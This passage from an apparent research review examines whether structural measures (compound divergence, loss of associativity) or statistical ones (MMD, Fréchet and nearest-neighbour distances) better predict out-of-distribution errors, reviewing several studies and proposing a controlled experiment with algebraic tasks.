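More training data reduces errors but doesn't remove the effect of divergence. In *-CFQ*, Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues (2020) trained transformers on up to nearly 900,000 questions. Even with the largest training sets, the error rate at a compound divergence of 0.2 was about ten times the rate at 0. They also cite Furrer and colleagues, who found that accuracy also falls as divergence rises in T5, a pretrained language model, and in networks designed to combine familiar parts.

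These networks are all old by 2026 standards, but researchers still use the splits to test new methods. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* uses the maximum-divergence splits of the film questions, and *Reinforcing Compositional Retrieval* (2025) uses ten COVR splits with unseen local structures. But we can't tell from a higher average score whether distance still predicts errors. To find out, researchers would need the accuracy of current models across the whole range of distances, and splits hard enough that the models still fail on some of them.

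### Statistical distances between sets of images

Statistical distances have had more success with images than a few well-known failures suggest. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, took a network trained to classify small photographs and tested it on versions with noise, blur, fog and other damage. They found pairs of test sets that were almost equally far from the training images but differed greatly in accuracy:

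| Measure | First test set: distance, accuracy | Second test set: distance, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 87.63, 66.5% | 88.35, 47.7% |
| Fréchet distance | 223.36, 61.1% | 224.04, 47.0% |

They conclude that such distances are unreliable. But in their main experiments, the Fréchet distance had an average R² of 0.85 to 0.87 on three collections of photographs, about as high as compound divergence had on the film questions. For the type of network in the table, it was 0.86, which would typically leave errors 38 percent as large as the overall spread in accuracy. The 19 kinds of damage at five strengths make 95 test sets, so it isn't surprising that a few pairs have nearly equal distances but very different accuracies.

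The test is also fairly easy for a distance measure to pass. Stronger blur moves images further from the originals and makes them harder to recognize, so any measure that rises with the strength of the damage will correlate with error. Comparing different kinds of damage at the same distance is a harder test, and the Fréchet distance failed it.

Xie and colleagues propose a score that groups the test images by the class the network assigns to them, then measures how far apart the groups' centres are in the network's internal features, rather than the distance between datasets. Its average R² was between 0.96 and 0.97. It probably does better than the Fréchet distance, which also counts changes that don't affect the network's predictions, because it depends on whether the network can still separate the images.

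Milbich, Sinha and colleagues (2021) studied a different task in *Characterizing Generalization under Out-Of-Distribution Shifts in Deep Metric Learning*. Given a photograph of a bird, car or product, their networks had to find another of the same kind, and none of the test kinds had appeared in training. The researchers swapped kinds between training and test to increase the Fréchet distance between the two sets. Accuracy fell steadily as the distance grew, for every method and on all three image collections.

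As with the film questions, the researchers built the splits to vary the measure and tested no rival measure. They also removed up to half of the data to reach the greatest distances, so smaller training sets could explain some of the fall in accuracy. Two methods that use a representative point for each kind of product lost much more accuracy than the others on the hardest splits.

### Comparing each case with its nearest neighbour

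A distance between whole datasets can hide the fact that some test cases have close matches in the training data and others have none. In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared two measures of this kind with one based on nearest neighbours. They used features from image-recognition networks to predict how neurons in the visual cortex of seven monkeys would respond to photographs. The test photographs differed from the training photographs in a property such as contrast or colour saturation, and the models' accuracy sometimes fell to a fifth of its usual level.

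The nearest-neighbour measure finds the most similar training image for each test image and averages the distances. Its rank correlation with accuracy was −0.45 across 15 splits in each of 109 recording sessions. It was a better predictor than either maximum mean discrepancy or the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell training images from test images. The classifier may have done worse because each split put all images above or below some threshold, or within a middle range, into the test set. If the classifier could separate the sets almost perfectly every time, its accuracy would barely vary with the size of the shift.

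A correlation of −0.45 still leaves about 80 percent of the variation in the ranks unexplained. Madan and colleagues also report −0.49 on splits they made by sorting images according to the same kind of distance, but the other splits are a fairer test.

The easiness score, which beat compound divergence, also uses the closest training match for each part of a test program. One of these two winning measures is structural and the other is statistical, but both beat measures that compare whole distributions. Finding the nearest training case may therefore matter as much as knowing the rules.

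A larger study of images supports the structural version of this idea. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 5,000 training runs on six image collections with known attributes, such as shape, size and colour. The study counted how many attributes a test image shared with the closest training image. Naming the size, shape and colour of a small blue cube, a combination missing from training, is easier for a network if training included small blue balls, which share two attributes, than if the closest training images share only one.

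Accuracy rose with this count in most cases, even though the researchers kept the amount and variety of training data the same. No network could generalize properly to test images with attribute values that never occurred in training, but nearly all were perfect when every combination of values had occurred. Camposampiero and colleagues didn't compare the count with a statistical distance, so we can't tell whether distance to the nearest training image in general appearance would have predicted accuracy equally well.

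### How varied was the training?

Two models can perform very differently on test tasks that are equally far from their training tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a simple family of tasks. Each task is a vector of ten weights, w, and the model has to predict y = w · x for a new x after seeing up to 50 examples in its prompt. The vectors all have length 1, so every task is a point on a sphere in ten dimensions, and the angle between two points measures how different the tasks are.

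The researchers trained 12 transformers, each on a wider range of tasks than the last. The first range covered only tasks within 15 degrees of a fixed point, the next covered tasks within 30 degrees, and so on up to the whole sphere at 180 degrees. Models trained on a narrow range did well inside it and worse outside. Once the range reached about 120 degrees, the models did about equally well on every task, including those on the far side of the sphere.

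A model trained on tasks within 120 degrees can solve a test task at 175 degrees, while a model trained within 60 degrees does poorly on one at 115 degrees. Both test tasks are 55 degrees from the nearest training task, so nearest-neighbour distance can't explain the difference.

The threshold of 120 degrees, out of a possible 180, includes about 94 percent of all tasks, because in ten dimensions most points on a sphere lie close to 90 degrees from any fixed point. A range of 105 degrees includes 78 percent. With noisy examples, the threshold rose to about 135 degrees, which includes more than 99 percent. Models therefore needed training on nearly the whole space to generalize to distant tasks, although those trained within 45 degrees already had some success outside their range.

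An ideal learner that knew the training range would never choose weights outside it, so it would do badly on distant tasks. The transformers succeeded because they hadn't learned that limit. As with prompts that break a grammar rule, the training data didn't determine how the models would behave on these tasks. On familiar tasks, though, models trained on a narrow range needed fewer examples than ordinary regression.

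*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes a similar trade-off. Error grew as the test task moved away from the most common training tasks. When training included more unusual tasks, error grew more slowly, but the models did worse on ordinary tasks. The paper's theory bounds the error using the largest ratio of a task's test probability to its training probability. This ratio is a statistical measure that accounts for the variety of training tasks.

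However, that ratio can't explain the threshold Goddard and colleagues found. Every task outside the training range has a training probability of zero, so the ratio is infinite whether the range is 60 or 120 degrees.

Training variety can have a threshold effect in other settings too. In *Facts in Stats* (2025), models learned sequences that combined a statistical pattern with facts in particular positions. When training had little variety, the models often put facts in the wrong place on new pairings of familiar patterns and positions. Above a threshold, more variety made little difference.

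More varied training data doesn't help with every kind of change. In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to classify inputs with a linear rule and attach whatever labels the prompt used. Only the model trained on the widest range of labels could handle labels it had never seen, but it did no better than the others when the test used a quadratic rule. A single measure of diversity therefore isn't enough to predict failure. Researchers also need to know whether training varied the property that changes in the test.

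### What the model has learned

The best distance also depends on the learned strategy. The table shows three changes to addition modulo 4 and how a network that had simply memorised the addition table would score on each:

| Change | Entries changed | Triples that stop associating | Accuracy from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified grid | 4 of 16 | 32 of 64 | 75% |
| XOR | 4 of 16 | 0 of 64 | 75% |
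| Names 0 and 1 swapped | 15 of 16 | 0 of 64 | 6.25% |

For this network, the share of changed entries predicts accuracy perfectly, while the loss of associativity does not predict it at all. Structural distance should be a better predictor than statistical distance for a network trained on groups whose letters changed meaning in every sequence. Swapping two names would make no difference to that network, and XOR would be just another group. Only the modified grid would remove laws the network might rely on.

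Even then, the number of broken laws could mislead, because a strategy can keep working when the laws it doesn't need are broken. For example, cancellation still worked when Todd and colleagues tested quasigroups.

*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) predicts out-of-distribution accuracy from a trained network's weights by identifying its circuits, the parts that work together to produce an answer. It looks for two kinds of failure, in which one class uses different circuits in different settings or different classes come to share the same circuits. The paper proves that a network with perfect out-of-distribution accuracy must have stable and distinct circuits, but this doesn't prove that such circuits guarantee accuracy. The approach also requires a trained network, whereas a distance between two tasks can indicate likely failure before training starts.

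### Has anyone compared the two kinds directly?

No published study appears to have compared a structural distance with a standard statistical one, such as maximum mean discrepancy, on a family of tasks graded by laws or rules, though a few have run similar tests.

Tsarkov and colleagues built a graded family of question sets from the film questions by extending a base set of 412 rules with rules for new vocabulary, new sentence structures or both. In one experiment, they kept the test questions fixed and added up to 8 million training questions from a related set. The more extra rules the related set had, the more slowly errors fell and the higher they remained. This held even when at least half of the training questions came from the original set, so dilution can't fully explain it. But extra rules also change the frequencies of words and phrases, and the researchers didn't check whether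 a statistical distance would have predicted the results equally well.

Their other results show that the number of added rules isn't enough to predict failure. Adding 43 rules, mainly for new sentence structures, raised the error rate almost as much as adding 387 rules for both sentence structure and vocabulary. Adding 326 rules, mainly for vocabulary, raised it less. Each test used a different set of questions, so the questions themselves could account for some of the difference.

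*Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) tests three levels of shift on a collection of reasoning tasks by holding out subtasks, then whole tasks, then entire categories. The overlap between the abilities needed in training and testing, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls from 0.74 to 0.51 to 0.29. With only three levels, nearly any measure that rises from one to the next would correlate strongly with a steady loss of accuracy.

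The letter experiments by Zhao and colleagues are closer in form to a direct comparison, since their theory includes both an operation-based score and a statistical distance. But the statistical distance couldn't rank most of those tests, and several had a performance ceiling near zero, which leaves little failure for either measure to explain.

### What would a fair contest look like?

A fair comparison needs tasks on which the two kinds of distance disagree. Algebra has such tasks, as the three changes to addition modulo 4 show. The experimenter should choose tasks that cover a wide range on both measures. Otherwise one measure could predict failure better just because the other hardly varied, as was the case with length in the film questions.

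Eight-element operations with cancellation would be suitable tests for a model trained on groups, as Todd and colleagues' was. Some should have an identity and others not, and the share of associative triples should vary within both sets. Before training any models, the experimenter would fix the exact form of every distance, including the kernel, the source of any features and the size of any structures to compare. Trying three versions of one distance and reporting only the best would give it an unfair advantage.

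The comparison also needs strong statistical measures. Single facts with randomly assigned letters can't reveal a loss of associativity, so the classifier and the other statistical measures should work on whole sequences of facts. At least one structural measure and one statistical measure should use nearest neighbours. Including simple predictors, such as the number of facts in the prompt, would show whether either kind of distance adds predictive value.

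Next comes the ceiling. For quasigroups of order 8 with 200 facts, it is about 99 percent, and guessing gives 12.5 percent. A useful score is

(accuracy − guessing) / (ceiling − guessing).

A model with 50 percent accuracy would score about 0.43. A random magma would have to be left out because its ceiling is the same as guessing, so calculating the score would require dividing by zero. Madan and colleagues similarly divided their models' accuracy by the highest accuracy possible given the noise in the neural recordings.

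The comparison should include transformers and at least two recurrent architectures, each trained several times from different initial weights. Some models should train on a few groups and others on many, to separate the effect of distance from that of variety. If one measure predicted failure better only for transformers, or only after training on a few groups, its advantage would reflect those models rather than the tasks.

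The decisive test would be to predict accuracy on relaxations not used for fitting. The experimenter could fit the relationship between distance and accuracy on quasigroups without an identity, publish predictions for non-associative loops, and only then test the models on the loops. Repeating this with other laws held out would show whether a distance predicts accuracy beyond the fitted cases.

The number of relaxations matters more than the number of questions. Ten thousand questions about one relaxation give a precise estimate of accuracy under it, but only one point on the graph of accuracy against distance. With 12 relaxations, an observed correlation of 0.8 between accuracy and distance would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.42 to 0.94, too wide to distinguish most competing distance measures. With 50 relaxations, the interval would run from about 0.67 to 0.88.

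If a classifier trained on whole sequences predicted accuracy as well as the share of associative triples did, researchers could measure the distance without knowing which laws had changed. Finding out which laws had changed would be worth the effort if the share of associative triples predicted accuracy better, at least for models that have learned to use those laws.
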